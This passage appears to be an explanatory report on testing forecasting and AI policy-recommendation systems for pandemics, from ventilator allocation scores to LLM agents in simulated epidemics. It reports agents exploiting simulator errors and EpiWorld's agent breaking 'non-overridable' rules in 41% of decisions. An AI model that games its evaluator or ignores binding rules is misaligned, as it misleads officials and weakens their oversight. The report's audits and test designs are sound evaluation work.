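The same forecast can be harmless or very harmful depending on the supply. The table shows the forecast of 80 and 40 again.

| Ventilators | Sent to A | Sent to B | Patients without one | Unavoidable | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
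| 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 57 | 40 | 17 |
| 140 | 93 | 47 | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| 200 | 133 | 67 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 270 | 180 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 60 ventilators, both regions use everything they get, and with 270, even B has enough. The loss is greatest when the supply equals the total need, because every idle ventilator could then have gone to a patient who needed one. An agency that doesn't yet know its supply should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

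A forecast that is too high is still a problem when officials are deciding how much to buy. A government that followed the second model and bought 280 ventilators would have 140 too many. IHME's early forecasts for New York were too high by thousands of intensive care beds and could have caused a similar mistake.

### The allocation score

Dividing resources in proportion to the central forecast ignores uncertainty. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) bases a forecast score on a better rule, long known in inventory management.

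One more ventilator helps a region only if the region would otherwise run short. If region B is more likely to run short than region A, moving a ventilator from A to B reduces the expected number of patients without one. The best division therefore makes the chance of a shortage equal everywhere. Each region gets the quantile xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(τ), where Fᵢ is the region's forecast distribution and the probability τ is the same for all regions, set so that the shares add up to K.

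Suppose the forecasts are 50 for A and 90 for B, with standard deviations of 5 and 20, and their errors follow a bell curve. With 165 ventilators, the best division is 55 and 110, one standard deviation above each central forecast, which leaves each region a 16% chance of running short. A proportional division would give them 59 and 106, with about a 4% chance of a shortage in A and 21% in B. With only 115 ventilators, the best division is 45 and 70. B gets less than its proportional share of 74 because, under a proportional division, its last ventilator would be more likely to stand idle than A's.

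To score a forecast, Gerding and colleagues work out the division of the supply that would be best if the forecast were right. Once the true needs are known, they calculate the decision loss of that division. A score of zero means that perfect knowledge of the needs would not have led to a better division. If the supply is uncertain, they average the score over a range of supply levels.

The weighted interval score can be derived in a similar way, but from the decision of how much to buy. If a unit costs C and each unmet need causes a loss of L, the best purchase is the quantile at level 1 − C/L. If L is ten times C, that is the 90% quantile. The weighted interval score in effect averages over many such buyers, so a forecast scores well by getting the level right in each place and earns no extra credit for comparing places correctly.

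The allocation score also doesn't account for fairness, as Gerding and colleagues acknowledge. In the original example, officials could give A 10 ventilators and B 90. Everyone in B would have one and 40 of the 50 patients in A would not, yet the score would still be zero, because 40 people go without in total. An agency that cares about fairness must therefore add a rule, such as a minimum share for each region.

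### How the score re-ranked COVID-19 forecasts

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave. They imagined a national supply of 15,000 units of a medical resource, with each new patient needing one, and used each model's forecasts to divide the supply among the 50 states and Washington, DC. They also divided it by population, which requires no forecast.

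On 3 January 2022, hospitals admitted about 19,600 patients, so around 4,600 would have gone without under any division. The table shows how many more would have gone without under each division, both on that date and on average over 13 weeks.

| Model or rule | Extra patients without, 3 January | Weighted interval score, 3 January | Extra patients without, average | Weighted interval score, average |
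|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| No-change baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |

Real forecasts show the same problem as the ventilator example. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score of ten models for 3 January but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were close to the outcome in many states, but an allocation based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had a worse interval score because its forecasts were generally too low, but they reflected the states' relative needs better and led to the best allocation.

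Over the whole period, the two scores disagreed much less. Both ranked the same four models highest, but in a different order. The choice of score therefore matters most when judging forecasts for a single week, which may be a week when hospitals face severe shortages.

Only the ensemble divided the supply better, on average, than a rule based on population, which anyone could apply with a census table. A forecasting system sold to guide allocation should have to beat both that rule and a division based on the latest counts.

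This exercise was hypothetical. The forecasters had submitted only a set of quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution. The teams might also have forecast differently if they had known about the score. Gerding and colleagues suggest that forecasting hubs announce the score in advance and ask teams to submit their allocations directly.

### Model rankings in California's counties

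Forecast errors in California varied a great deal by county, so they did not cancel out as they would if they were the same proportion everywhere. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), who work for the department that runs CalCAT, the state's modelling tool, examined a year of its forecasts up to February 2022 in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*. All the models were conventional.

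The models were ranked in 55 counties for each variant's wave, based on both accuracy and how often a forecast was available. LEMMA came first in 20 counties during the Alpha wave. The ensemble came first in 21 during Delta and 22 during Omicron, when a simple growth model came first in 20. No model came first in more than 40% of counties in any wave.

The most accurate model also changed within individual counties. In San Diego County, LEMMA was the most accurate two weeks ahead during Alpha, but COVID NearTerm was the most accurate on more days than any other model during Delta and Omicron. The Columbia model came last overall, yet it was usually the most accurate in tiny Trinity County during Delta.

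When White and colleagues compared pairs of models only where both had made forecasts, COVID NearTerm and LEMMA beat the ensemble. But COVID NearTerm made no forecasts for the rural north of the state. The ensemble was less accurate in small counties, partly because fewer models covered them. Chance also matters more there, because a few extra patients can fill a large share of a small hospital's beds.

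Using the best model for each county can make an allocation worse if the models err in opposite directions. Suppose two counties will each need 100 beds, and a model that is 20% too high predicts 120 for both. A state that divides 200 beds in proportion to the forecasts gives each county 100, and nobody goes without. If the state replaces the second county's forecast with one from a model that is 20% too low, the counties get 120 and 80 beds, and 20 patients go without, even though each forecast is still off by 20%.

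White and colleagues measured each county's forecast error, not the allocations that would have followed, so their study doesn't show how often this would happen. They identified the winning model two weeks ahead 66% of the time from local conditions such as vaccination and transmission. That figure comes from within the same year, so it doesn't show that an agency could pick the winner for the next variant. A state that mixes models should replay past weeks with the mixture and calculate the decision loss.

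### Why vaccines need a different forecast

Gerding and colleagues exclude vaccines from their calculation because a ventilator meets a need that already exists, while a vaccine changes how many people will fall ill later. Sending doses wherever a model forecasts the most cases can therefore be a mistake even if the forecast is perfect.

Two regions have equal populations. Region A has twice as many new infections as region B, but its reproduction number is 0.8, so its epidemic is shrinking, while B's is 1.3. Preventing one infection also prevents the infections it would have led to. Over six rounds of transmission, counting the first, that comes to about 3.7 infections in A (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on) and about 12.8 in B, by the same calculation. A dose in A is twice as likely to prevent an infection directly, which raises its relative value to 7.4, but this is still below 12.8, so B should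 get the doses first.

This leaves out the weeks a vaccine takes to work and the risk that B's growth will slow by itself. The answer may change again if the aim is to protect the people most likely to die, so someone has to choose the aim before a modeller can decide what to predict.

### Relief money based on past revenue

A system can measure the wrong thing accurately. In March 2020, the US Congress created a fund, which eventually grew to $178 billion, to help hospitals and other health care providers through the pandemic. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* (Buxbaum, 2025) reports that nearly every hospital received 2% of its past net revenue. This formula was fixed and used no forecast or AI.

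Revenue was a poor proxy for need because it also depends on prices and how well insured the patients are. Suppose two hospitals each treat 200 COVID-19 patients, but one previously had annual revenue of $500 million and the other $200 million. They would receive $10 million and $4 million, or $50,000 and $20,000 per patient. More accurate arithmetic would not close this gap, because it comes from using revenue to measure need. *Allocation of CARES Act Funding Across Hospitals* (Mullainathan, 2020) explains why funding based on revenue disadvantages hospitals with many Black patients, who typically receive less treatment for the same diagnosis and so bring in less revenue.

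*Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (2020), by Kakani, Chandra and colleagues including Mullainathan, compared funding with need across 3,124 counties. The counties with the highest share of Black residents received $506 per resident, against $380 elsewhere, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). But among counties that received the same amount, those with the highest share of Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition.

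A useful audit for any allocation system is to group recipients by what they received and check whether need is the same within each group. If two counties each get $400 per resident, but one has 10 COVID-19 patients per 1,000 people and the other has 20, the second gets half as much per patient.

Kakani and colleagues mostly used payments estimated from the formula, not the actual ones. The health department told CNN that it had based payments on revenue because other approaches would have taken much longer (KVIA's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests*). Speed is a good reason for using revenue in the first payments, when hospitals feared they couldn't pay their staff, but a weaker one for later payments, since hospitals were by then reporting their COVID-19 cases.

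The department then corrected course by giving $21 billion to about 950 hospitals with many COVID-19 cases and $13 billion to about 900 that served poorer patients and made little profit. Both payments had strict cut-offs. A hospital with 160 cases by 10 June 2020, one short of the cut-off, got nothing from the first fund unless it met one of two other thresholds.

*Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (Buxbaum and Rak, 2021) examined actual payments to 2,709 hospitals up to early February 2021. Hospitals serving communities with a very high share of Black residents received more, but those with very few privately insured patients received less, according to Healthcare Dive, which also reports that the paper recommended giving past revenue less weight and using a broader set of hospital and community characteristics.

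Matching funds more closely to need may still not produce more care. Buxbaum compared 555 hospitals close to the cut-offs. Those that qualified for the extra funds received about $100,000 per bed, roughly twice as much as the others. Their operating margins rose by 1.4 percentage points more in 2020, but he found no detectable difference in spending, staffing or the care of Medicare inpatients. The care data covered only some of the hospitals' patients, and some equipment could not be bought in 2020. Even so, an agency that wants more beds should ask where money would create them, which may not be at the hospitals under the most strain.

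### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of vaccinations and used a formula to decide which employees came first. That round included only seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of its COVID-19 patients. Hospital leaders at first blamed the algorithm. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) points out that it was a rule-based formula with no machine learning, which means people had written every rule it followed.

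The formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Employees earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, which most residents are not, and for the amount of COVID-19 in their job and department. Residents, who rotate between units, said they got no points for location because they had no assigned "location" (Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020)). If so, the formula treated missing information as no exposure.

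Someone who checked the allocation for 10,000 doses would have approved it, because the fault was visible only at the smaller number actually available. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the first 10,000 doses would have covered most residents and fellows, but that leaders had not realised almost none of them would be in the first 5,000.

Ross and Brodwin report that the formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths more than infections. The choice of aim can change who should be vaccinated first. In an invented example, 1% of 68-year-olds who work from home will catch the virus in the next few months, and 2% of those infected will die. Among 30-year-old residents, 20% will catch it and 0.02% of those infected will die. Per 10,000 people, there would be 100 infections and 2 deaths among the home workers, and 2,000 infections and 0.4 deaths among the residents.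 If only staff deaths count, the home workers should go first.

That is a poor aim for a hospital. Infected staff can't work and may infect their patients, and hospitals received early doses because their staff were exposed. The epidemiologist Whitney Robinson objected at the time that Stanford had applied an age rule to a group selected for its exposure. Ziad Obermeyer, one of Kakani's colleagues on the relief study, also thought the formula gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of infection, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

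Obermeyer had found a similar error in software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software used health spending as a measure of illness, so it rated Black patients, who tend to spend less, as healthier than equally sick white patients. He and his colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Stanford dropped the formula and asked department heads who was at highest risk. Its revised method put people in emergency, intensive care and COVID-19 units first, then other parts of the hospital, then outpatient and remote work, and still considered age and health. Within days, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco had put everyone who worked in its high-exposure areas, including cleaners, in the same group from the start.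 Just over half of its first 896 vaccinations went to nurses and residents.

Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that a trial run would have exposed the problem. An agency can do a trial run in an afternoon by applying the formula to the real list of people with the real number of doses, then counting the recipients by job, age and workplace. It should also check for any blank fields that the formula treats as zero.

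### Greece's border tests

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but had far too few tests for all of them. From 6 August to 1 November, a reinforcement-learning system called Eva decided whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, later published in *Nature*) describes how Eva worked.

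Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped travellers by country and sometimes by region, and revised the groups weekly. Every day it used recent test results to estimate what share of each group was infected. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a raw percentage from a small group would be misleading. For example, one positive among 20 tests is 5%. Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls such estimates towards the average of the other groups. If that average is given the same weight as 1,000 tests with 2 positives, the estimate becomes 3/1,020, or 0.3%.

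Eva gave each group a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, so groups with little data also received tests. If Eva had tested only the groups with the highest estimates, it would have collected no new data on the others and would have missed an outbreak there. It also took account of tests still at the laboratory, where results took up to two days.

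Suppose there are 1,000 tests a day, and 4 in 1,000 travellers from country A are infected, compared with 1 in 1,000 from country B. Using every test on A finds 4 infections a day. Moving 100 tests to B for exploration reduces that to 3.7. If B's rate then jumps to 10 in 1,000, those 100 tests find about seven infections a week instead of fewer than one, and the system can move most of its tests to B. With 900 tests on B and 100 on A, it finds 9.4 infections a day, compared with 4 if it had kept every test on A.

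Greece had too few tests to explore every country equally, so the system had to choose where uncertainty mattered most. If 1% of a country's travellers are infected, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Doing this for all 193 countries on Greece's list would take about 58,000 tests, while Greece tested around 49,000 households a week in peak season.

The table shows how many asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found for every one that another method would have found with the same number of tests.

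| Alternative method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| By cases per person in the home country | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| By deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| By share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The advantage of targeting shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Targeting adds nothing if a country can test everyone.

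These are estimates, since Greece didn't run the other methods alongside Eva, but the reasoning behind them is sound. If Eva tested 40% of a group and random testing would have tested 20%, random testing would have found about half as many of that group's infections. This calculation works only if every group had some tests, so exploration also made the system auditable. Eva's developers did the evaluation, and they measured infections found at the border, which doesn't show how much less the virus spread inside Greece.

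Officials still decided when to take the more drastic step of requiring travellers from a country to show a negative test before arrival. Eva suggested candidates, and the government chose ten countries over the summer. The requirement cut travel from a country by about 39%. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva detected in peak season.

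Most European countries based such decisions on published cases, deaths and positive test rates. Bastani and colleagues tested whether these figures could identify the countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. Machine-learning models given the figures scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding an adjustment for each country raised the score only to 0.62. Some of the failure may come from errors in Eva's estimates, which the test treated as correct. But the published figures also measured residents who seek tests rather than tourists who feel well, and they typically lagged behind infections among travellers by nine days. A border agency can avoid both problems by testing a small sample of arrivals from each major country, including countries it believes are safe.

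## Testing AI systems that recommend policies

Eva tested some travellers from every group, so its developers could estimate what other testing methods would have found. Nobody can do the same for a lockdown, because a region can't close its restaurants and keep them open in the same week. Officials can check a forecast of 490 patients against the actual number the following Monday, but they can't check a recommendation to close restaurants that way, because its value is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the restaurants had stayed open.

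Assigning lockdowns to regions at random would solve this in principle, but *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) notes that real-world experiments raise ethical concerns. Developers therefore test recommenders in simulators, where a recommender can do well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

Suppose a region has always closed its restaurants and parks in the same weeks, and transmission has fallen by 30% each time. Closing the restaurants caused the whole fall, but a model attributes it to closing the parks. The model's forecasts will be accurate as long as both close at the same time. But an optimiser that uses the model to find the cheapest way to cut transmission by 30% will recommend closing only the parks, and transmission won't fall at all. The more policies an optimiser tries, the more likely it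 is to find one that looks good only because of an error like this.

### The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge

In May 2020, a team led by Risto Miikkulainen, of the University of Texas at Austin and the IT company Cognizant, published *From Prediction to Prescription*. It describes two kinds of neural network. A predictor learned from past data how restrictions had affected case numbers, and prescriptors proposed new restrictions. The team created many prescriptors, scored each by its predicted results, and repeatedly copied and varied the best ones. They used the predictor because testing every prescriptor on a real population would have been impossible or far too costly.

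XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, tested such systems in a $500,000 contest. In the first phase, from November 2020 to January 2021, teams predicted cases, and the judges could compare the predictions with real counts. In the second, which ended in February, the best teams recommended restrictions meant to keep both cases and the cost of the restrictions low, according to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024) reports 102 teams from 23 countries and 169 submitted prescriptors, the systems that recommend restrictions. The contest supplied the cost of each restriction, which IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?* called a problem in itself.

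The winners came from Valencia in Spain. Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues explain in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* that the organisers' predictor scored every team's recommendations. This made the comparison between teams fair, but the best score went to the recommendations that suited that predictor best. The Valencian team could not check its prescriptor against real outcomes.

The team had about 7.8 million combinations of restrictions to choose from. It noticed that any given combination led to the same predicted growth in every country after about 21 days in force, so it could rank combinations without considering where they would be used. Real restrictions work better in some places than in others, because places implement them differently and people respond differently. The shortcut therefore probably relied on a simplification in the prediction model. It was a sensible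 way to win the contest, but a government following the advice would have needed to know about it.

Valencia's government used only the team's forecasts during the wave of December 2020 to February 2021. Lozano and colleagues list developing the prescriptor within the government as future work. Valencia is therefore evidence that a government found AI forecasts useful, not that AI-recommended restrictions worked. Even that evidence comes from insiders. According to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*, Nuria Oliver, one of the team's two coordinators, was also a commissioner for the region's president.

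### A score that leaves out the cost of restrictions

Abdollahi and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning model on pandemic data from 186 countries. Every week the model chose one of three levels of lockdown and one of three levels of travel restriction. By the end of the simulated comparison, its cumulative score was about 12.5%, against 9.5% for real governments. It suspended flights in 98% of its decisions, usually with limits on gatherings, and never chose a strict lockdown.

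This is weak evidence for moderate restrictions, because the score rewarded fewer infections, fewer deaths and more recoveries but did not penalize restrictions. A system that had learned that strict lockdowns reduce infections should have used them constantly. One likely explanation for why it didn't is that governments imposed strict lockdowns when their epidemics were already bad, so the data linked lockdowns with bad outcomes. Rewarding recoveries is also odd, since people can only recover if they have been infected.

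An auditor can find problems like these by reading the scoring formula and working out which policy would score highest. If that policy is absurd, or if the system chose a different one for no clear reason, the test results are weak evidence of which policy is best.

### A simulated mayor

Three experiments published in 2026 put large language models in charge of the response to simulated epidemics. In the simplest, *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week for a simulated year, the mayor received the latest case figures and a few memories of earlier weeks, then chose a shutdown level between 0% and 100%. An SEIR model calculated how the epidemic developed in response.

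A full shutdown cut transmission by 80%. The disease had an R0 of 2, so the mayor needed a 62.5% shutdown to hold R at 1 early in the epidemic (2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.625) = 1).

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested two possible improvements. The first was to average the answers of ten copies of the model. The second was to add a paragraph to the prompt explaining how infections cause more infections, how immunity slows them and how restrictions affect both. They ran each set-up ten times in two versions of the city. In one version, people changed their behaviour only when the mayor ordered it. In the other, they also became more careful as cases rose, enough to halve transmission at 2,000 cases a day.

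| Set-up | Infections if people only follow orders | Infections if people also react to cases |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Baseline | Baseline |
| Ten agents, averaged | About a third more | Slightly more |
| One agent with the explanation | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten agents with the explanation | About half | About a third fewer |

Averaging usually improves forecasts, but the second row shows that it may not improve decisions. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one copy that lifts every restriction can make the average worse, and that averaging makes policy slower to change. The second explanation is more convincing, because a single agent would also make the occasional bad choice. The previous week's shutdown level was the strongest predictor of the next one. Suppose one copy in ten recommends moving from no shutdown to 50%, and the other nine recommend none.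 A single agent has a 10% chance of making that jump each week, and then tends to stay at 50%. The average of ten copies rises only to 5%, and all ten start from 5% the following week.

The explanation helped in both cities, but it described the rules of each simulated city exactly, including whether people would be careful without orders. No expert could give a real mayor such a reliable account. The explanation also told the agent that stronger shutdowns mean fewer infections, which may have encouraged stricter policy in general. In the first city, the agent imposed stronger restrictions after reading it. In the second, average restrictions were similar in all four set-ups, so the improvement there came mainly from acting sooner. The study didn't put a value on the harm done by shutdowns, so it can't show which set-up was best overall.

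The simulated disease also spread slowly. With people exposed for four days and infectious for ten, an R0 of 2 gives a doubling time of about 11 days, so cases grow by roughly half between one weekly decision and the next. COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled in about three days before restrictions, growing about fivefold in a week. An agent that only reacts to last week's figures would do much worse against a disease that spreads that fast.

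### Agents that manage travel between US states

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave each US state its own agent and let the agents exchange messages. In the main version, the agents could postpone travel or bring it forward, but not reduce it. If 80,000 people were due to travel from one state to another over eight weeks, the receiving state's agent might admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth.

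The simulation covered April to December 2020. Across 20 states, the agents' policies reduced infections by 39.0% and deaths by 27.0% compared with what actually happened. In a smaller test with five states, the reductions were 25.7% and 34.0%. In that test, moving trips at random gave worse results than the real travel pattern. Simple rules based on expert experience gave better results than what actually happened, but the agents' policies did better still.

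A different strategy shows why total infections are not enough to judge a policy. Each agent could halve arrivals from one other state for two weeks, and the displaced travellers went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. The strategy worked when every state restricted arrivals from the same place, because the travellers had nowhere else to go. In some rounds the agents failed to coordinate, and the travellers went to the states that had not restricted them.

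The 39% probably overstates what such a system could achieve. The prompts gave the agents the actual travel volumes for the coming weeks, which no agency would have known. Shi and colleagues had also fitted the simulator to recorded cases and deaths from the same epidemic it then replayed, so the agents were never tested on a disease that behaved differently from the simulated one. The size of the effect is also surprising, because the number of trips stayed the same. By April 2020 the virus was already spreading within every state, and changing the dates of journeys makes little difference to that spread. Repeating the test in a second simulator, built by people with different views about how much travel matters, would be a good check on the result.

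### EpiWorld's results inside and outside its own model

Memon and colleagues ran a second simulator for EpiWorld, the system in which a language-model agent proposes restrictions and a learned epidemic model predicts their effects. The learned model has the same role as the predictor in the XPRIZE contest, so the agent could exploit the model's errors in the same way.

Memon and colleagues trained the epidemic model on real US data from December 2020 to September 2021 and tested the agent on the Omicron wave of early 2022. The model predicted that the agent's policies would have cut hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59.3%, from 406 per 100,000 people under the policies actually in force to about 165. It predicted 1,544 per 100,000 without any restrictions. Neither the agent's policies nor a complete lack of restrictions was tried, so nobody can check these two predictions.

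Memon and colleagues could use a second simulator only for synthetic epidemics of COVID-19 and flu, not for the real US data. For COVID-19, the agent's policies reduced hospitalisations by 22.0% in the learned model and by 25.5% in the second simulator. Five other methods each performed similarly in both, and all six ranked in the same order. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't merely exploiting errors in the learned model.

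However, the second simulator also generated the data used to build the learned model, so the two share the same assumptions about how restrictions reduce transmission. If those assumptions are wrong, a bad policy could pass both tests. EpiWorld's largest reported gain, 59.3%, has the weakest support because it didn't get even this check.

Memon and colleagues also compared the agent with a simple rule that tightened restrictions as the epidemic became more severe. In the second simulator, the rule reduced hospitalisations by 21.4% and the language model by 36.5%, with restrictions of about the same average strictness. These figures come from a different set of runs and aren't comparable with the 25.5%. The rule serves the same purpose as the no-change baseline for a forecast. Without it, readers could have credited the language model with the whole 36.5% reduction, without knowing that a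 simple rule achieved 21.4%.

### Lessons from the wrong epidemic

EpiWorld also learns from its simulated epidemics. After each batch, a program looks for patterns and stores them as "lessons" that adjust the estimates the agent uses. Lessons from California and New York reduced hospitalisations in other states by a further 9.0% when the disease was the same.

The result reversed when Memon and colleagues applied lessons from the Omicron wave to a simulated first wave, in which nobody was immune. Hospitalisations rose by 12.1% across five states. One lesson had lowered the expected effect of restrictions, which was reasonable under Omicron but made the agent respond too weakly to a new disease.

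The results varied widely between states. Hospitalisations rose by 29.5% in Nevada and 5.7% in Washington, barely changed in Kansas and Minnesota, and fell by 7.5% in South Carolina. Without Nevada, the overall increase would be about 3.6%. Five states are too few to estimate the usual harm, but an increase of nearly 30% in one of them is a good reason to test for harm.

Memon and colleagues give another explanation, which should worry an auditor more. The lesson corrected for a model of the real Omicron wave that predicted too many hospitalisations. The model of the first wave predicted too few, so the same correction increased its error. If this is right, what the system stored as knowledge about epidemics was partly knowledge about one simulator's faults. An agency should therefore delete or switch off such lessons when it changes the epidemic model, as well as when the disease changes.

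### Intervals that are too narrow and rules that don't bind

EpiWorld estimates uncertainty by running five versions of the learned model and measuring how much their predictions differ. Its 95% intervals contained about 68% of outcomes, or 73% for hospitalisations. If the errors follow a bell curve, intervals with 68% coverage would need to be almost twice as wide to reach 95%. For a region with 500 beds, an interval of 440 to 490 patients suggests there will be enough beds. Widened that much, the interval would be about 416 to 514, and the region might run out.

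The five versions still usually disagreed most where the forecast turned out to be worst. Officials could use this disagreement to decide which forecasts to distrust, but not how many spare beds to keep.

The agent's instructions also contained rules that set the strongest measures it could propose in each situation. The rules were based on guidance from the World Health Organization and other public-health bodies, and were labelled "non-overridable". In 2,640 decisions with real US data, 41% of the agent's proposals broke these rules.

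Most of these departures were mild. In 39% of all decisions, the agent kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining and the rules called for less. Memon and colleagues classed only the remaining departures, about 50 decisions or 2% of the total, as unsafe, and the system passes those to a person for approval.

An instruction in a prompt is therefore not a reliable barrier. If a measure must never take effect without approval, ordinary software has to block it after the language model answers. But a filter that strictly enforced EpiWorld's rules would have rejected about 1,080 proposals, most of which were for cautious and cheap measures. The agency has to test the rules as well as the agent, by reading a sample of the proposals they would block.

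### Sensitivity to wording

Adding one paragraph to the prompt cut infections in the simulated mayor's city by about a third, although the paragraph contained no new data about the outbreak. If wording can improve decisions that much, it can presumably also make them worse. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan kept the rest of the prompt fixed, so the experiment doesn't show which other sentences mattered. The instruction that the city should stay open by default is an obvious candidate.

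The same prompt also has what looks like a mistake in its case numbers. It gives the mayor a flu-season figure of 700 cases a week for scale, but the number it presents as last week's cases is a daily average. When the city had 700 new infections a day, or 4,900 a week, the mayor would have seen "700" and could have concluded that the epidemic was no worse than flu. All the set-ups shared this wording, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but it may have made every version of the mayor react late.

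The mayor's memory had a similar effect. The program reminded the mayor of five past weeks, chosen partly at random, and the mayor tended to impose lighter restrictions when those weeks had more cases. Two mayors facing identical outbreaks could therefore choose different policies because the program had reminded them of different weeks.

An agency can measure how much wording affects the advice by writing 20 versions of the same briefing, varying the order, phrasing and units but not the facts, and giving each version to the system ten times. If the average recommended shutdown level is between 38% and 42% for every version, wording hardly matters. If the averages range from 20% to 70%, the advice depends on how the briefing is written. In the simulated city, a 20% shutdown would leave R at about 1.7 early in the epidemic, while a 70% shutdown would reduce it to about 0.9.

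### Using language models only to read policy documents

A more cautious design does not let the language model recommend policies. *SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to read policy documents and record what each measure was, when it began and how strict it was. An SEIR model with a learned component for people's behaviour then makes the forecasts and compares policies. The language model's output is a short table that staff can check and save, so a second run starts from the same inputs.

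The language model still makes mistakes. On 50 documents that people had already labelled, it scored 0.82 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a program based on fixed rules scored 0.67. Compared with using the human labels, the forecast error was 14% larger with the language model's table, 43% larger with the rule-based program's table, and 116% larger with no policy information.

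The epidemic model still needs testing under this design. When Wang and colleagues changed the assumed transmission rate by 20%, the estimated effect of a policy changed by up to 114%, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same in 95% of these tests. Officials can therefore trust such a model more to rank policies than to predict how many cases each would prevent.

For most agencies, this is the better design for now. It gives up the improvement in timing that EpiWorld's agent showed over a simple rule, but that improvement has been seen only in simulators. Errors in a table are also much easier to find than errors in an argument for a lockdown.

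### Older models and newer ones

All three experiments used language models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Shi and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, and the newest model in the EpiWorld tests was GPT-5. Current models may well make mistakes like confusing daily and weekly figures less often.

A stronger model doesn't always give better results in these tests. In EpiWorld's synthetic epidemic, policies from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, led to half as many hospitalisations as GPT-5's. That comparison doesn't include the harm caused by restrictions, so Qwen may simply have recommended stricter ones. A more capable model may also be better at finding a simulator's errors. An agency should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, and repeat the tests when the supplier replaces it.

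### A test sequence

Before the first test, the agency should write down what counts as success, taking into account the harm and expense of restrictions, and choose a simple rule that the system has to beat. The tests below are ordered so that those where failure does the least harm come first, and a system that fails one should not go on to the next.

1. **An independent simulator.** Another team should build it, with different assumptions about how restrictions work. The agency then runs the recommended policy, the simple rule and the real historical policy through it. If a 40% gain shrinks to 5%, the system was probably exploiting its own simulator. Using several simulators is better still. OECD's *Pandemic Resilience* (2025) describes an ensemble that predicts the effects of restrictions on both the epidemic and the economy. Results should be separate for each region, so that an average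 can't hide another Nevada.

2. **An unseen disease.** The agency freezes the prompts and stored lessons, then changes the doubling time, the severity and the level of immunity. It should also include measures that the system has never met. Wang and colleagues trained models on data with only mild restrictions and then simulated a strict lockdown. The neural network that had been the most accurate until then had its error rise by 1,142%, compared with 53% for their own model.

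3. **Repeated runs.** Ten runs are too few to find rare failures. If a system gives disastrous advice in 10% of runs, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten without doing so. After 300 runs without a disaster, the true rate is probably below 1%. The report should describe the worst runs as well as the average.

4. **Reworded inputs.** The 20 briefings described above are a reasonable start. The agency should also change facts that ought to matter, for example by doubling the number of patients, and check that the advice changes in the right direction.

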